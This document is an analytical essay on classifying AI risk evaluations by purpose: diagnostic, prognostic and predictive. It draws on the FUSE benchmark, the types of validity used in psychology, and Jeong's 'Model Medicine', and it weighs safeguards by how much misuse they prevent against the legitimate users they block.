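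Classifying evaluations by what they test and how is better for deciding whether two results are comparable. The most important distinction is between a model's capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do). Opus 5.5's low refusal rate is a propensity, and its cyber scores reflect capabilities. A full description would also cover the elicitation effort, the source of the correct answers and who or what graded the responses. If two biology scores differ in all these respects, a reader may learn little from comparing them about which model is more dangerous, even if both tests are diagnostic and use the same method.

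FUSE is most useful for locating a problem. Jin and colleagues argue that measuring knowledge alone overstates the risk, because a knowledgeable model may refuse, while measuring defence alone understates it, because a model that usually refuses may still occasionally give a very usable answer. They report harm as two numbers: how often a model fails to comply and how bad its answers are when it complies. They also separate refusals by the model from replies that an outside filter silently drops, a distinction whose importance SecureBio's finding shows. Dropped replies reached 78.6% in one case.

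All three FUSE stages describe a model as it is now, so sorting by purpose alone would normally class them all as diagnostic. Jin and colleagues refuse to combine them into a single score, since the three use different units, and the correlations between them across twelve models were only 0.33 to 0.56. With so few models, those correlations are very uncertain, but they give no reason to treat one stage as a substitute for another.

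FUSE's grading shows why purpose matters. Three human experts who checked a sample of results agreed closely with one another. The AI grader ranked answers in roughly the same order as the experts, but its harm scores averaged 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. An answer that the experts scored at 40 might therefore get about 58 and wrongly exceed a cut-off of 50. Jin and colleagues use the grader only to rank models. A developer who wanted to apply a threshold would first have to correct the scores, and the FUSE labels don't indicate that this is necessary.

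Psychologists classify the evidence for a test instead of the test itself. They distinguish several types of validity.

- **Content validity** means that the questions cover the whole skill.
- **Concurrent validity** means that scores agree with a better measure taken at about the same time. Diagnostic evaluations need this.
- **Predictive validity** means that scores forecast a later outcome. Prognostic evaluations need this, despite the name.
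- **Construct validity** means that the test measures the underlying trait.

These categories help find the weakness in a particular test. For instance, Anthropic's expert exercise might have good content validity because the participants did realistic research, but its concurrent validity is unknown because nobody has compared the graders' scores with success in a laboratory. The medical scheme groups content and construct validity under analytical validation, with less detail about how they differ.

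None of the four usual types of validity covers the claim that a safeguard works better on some models than on others. Psychologists study such effects in education, where one teaching method may suit weaker pupils and another stronger ones. They call this an aptitude-treatment interaction and don't list it as one of the types. An evaluator who used only those four types could validate a virology test thoroughly and still have no evidence about which models need a filter.

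### Model Medicine

Model Medicine is the most ambitious medical classification of AI research. Jeong, who has a medical degree, anticipates the objection that treating AI models as patients anthropomorphizes them. He replies that the parallel is structural, because medicine and AI research have the same problem whether or not models are alive.

A doctor can't see a patient's liver, so she looks for signs such as yellow skin, asks about symptoms, orders tests, compares the results with known diseases, tries a treatment and checks what happens. An engineer has to work through similar steps to find out why a model makes something up, because the cause isn't directly visible. Jeong argues that medicine has spent centuries learning to do this for complex systems that nobody can observe fully, so AI researchers would waste effort by starting again. He adds that researchers now work in separate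 groups without a common language, and that a medical map would show how their work connects. Studies of a model's internal parts, for example, would be classed as anatomy and physiology.

The argument is persuasive about diagnosis, but it also applies to fields other than medicine. Mechanics find faults in engines they can't see into, and psychologists infer traits they can't observe. AI developers can also examine models much more closely than doctors can examine patients, since they can copy a model, rerun it and inspect every number inside it. The better reason to borrow from medicine is that medical researchers have worked out in detail how to tell a prognostic marker from a predictive one. Their method applies wherever someone has to choose which cases to treat.

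The clinical branch of Model Medicine covers the description of symptoms, the classification of conditions, diagnosis, treatment and prevention, but has no separate heading for prognosis. The 107 virology questions would therefore fall under diagnostics whether a developer used them to judge a finished model or to forecast the next one.

Model Medicine is also unfinished, as Jeong acknowledges. He and several AI systems built a working tool, Neural MRI, that scans a model's internal activity, and tried it on four cases. But his index of model temperament has not been validated beyond initial case studies, three of the five layers in his diagnostic framework are still concepts, and his account of treatment is entirely theoretical. Predictive evaluations require a treatment with measured effects, so Model Medicine is of little use for them for now.

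Jeong's distinction between a model's **core** and its **shells** helps in choosing the patient. The core is the numbers the model learned in training, and the shells include its instructions, surroundings and hardware. The same core can behave very differently in different shells, much as people with the same genes can differ in health. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share a core but differ in their safeguards and in who may use them. An evaluator who reports that "Claude 5.2" has a dangerous capability should specify whether she means the core or one of the products.

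### A capability is not a disease

The main objection to any medical scheme is that people may want a dangerous capability, whereas they don't want a disease. The same pair of products illustrates this. Organisations doing useful work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply to use Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards, because they want the skills that Fable 5.2's safeguards are meant to restrict. OpenAI likewise planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber skills first to a group of testers and then to more users for defence. Jeong's named conditions are mostly malfunctions, such as a conflict between a model's core and its instructions, but a model that gives excellent advice on growing viruses is working well.

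The objection doesn't affect diagnosis itself. Diagnostic and prognostic evaluations need a definite condition or event, but the calculations are the same whether or not anyone wants it. Pregnancy isn't a disease, and many women hope for it, but researchers still measure a pregnancy test's sensitivity and specificity, and doctors can forecast when the baby will arrive.

It matters much more for treatment. A drug that shrinks a tumour without side effects leaves the patient better off, but a safeguard that lowers a model's virology score leaves vaccine researchers worse off, as well as perhaps attackers. A developer therefore has to judge a safeguard by the harm it prevents and the benefit it destroys, rather than by how much capability it removes.

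Suppose 10,000 people want advanced help with virology and ten of them would misuse it. A filter stops eight of the ten but also blocks 300 legitimate users, so it is worth having if stopping one misuser matters more than blocking about 38 legitimate users. If the developer then checks credentials and restores access to 250 of the 300 without letting in any more misusers, the filter blocks only about six legitimate users for each misuser it stops, even though the model's capability and its score have not changed.

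For this reason, the choice of safeguard may depend more on the users than on the model. Filtering virology out of the training data takes the skill away from everyone, while checking credentials takes it away only from people who fail the check. A predictive evaluation comparing the two would need to measure one outcome for misusers and another for legitimate users. Cancer trials also report side effects alongside survival, but the same patient gets both the benefit and the side effects, so the patient can decide whether to accept the treatment. An AI safeguard mostly protects different people from those who lose access, so the choice can't be left to the individual in the same way.

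A controlled drug may be a closer comparison than a disease. Morphine is valuable in a hospital and dangerous on the street, and governments control who can get it without trying to make it weaker. In this comparison, the model is an exposure and its users are the patients, which is already one of the options in a context-of-use statement. The three purposes still apply, because an evaluator can ask whether the exposure is dangerous now, how the danger will grow, and for which users a restriction does the most good.

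The objection also exposes a conflict of interest that doctors rarely have. A model that does well at science attracts customers, but its developer may have to restrict it for the same reason. The developer chooses the cut-off at which the capability counts as dangerous, which is another argument for fixing cut-offs in advance and letting outsiders check them.

### Replacing the old labels or adding one

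Purpose would make a poor replacement for the existing classifications. Five of the eight uses in Anthropic's summary fall into one category, and a reader couldn't tell from that category that they cover biology, cyberattacks and AI research, or that one is a test of safeguards. Developers also choose staff and equipment by the method of a test, and governments assign responsibility by the type of risk, so they would keep using those labels even if a new scheme were introduced.

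Adding a purpose label would take very little work, and OpenAI could do it by extending its existing headings. The label should apply to each use of a result, not to the test. Anthropic would then list its cyber scores twice, once as diagnostic evidence about the model and once as the reason for a wider margin against jailbreaks, which would make it easy to see that the second use lacks evidence. The label would also need two values beyond the three purposes, "response" for before-and-after tests of a safeguard and "exploratory" for tests that don't yet inform a decision.

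Evaluators would have to check that different people apply the labels in the same way. Using the cyber scores to justify a wider margin is a borderline case, since one reader might call it predictive and another might see only a cautious cut-off for a more dangerous model. In perhaps a week, two people could independently label every result in ten published system cards and calculate their agreement, corrected for chance. If they often disagreed, the developers' statements of purpose would probably be too vague, and developers would have to supply the labels themselves before running the tests.
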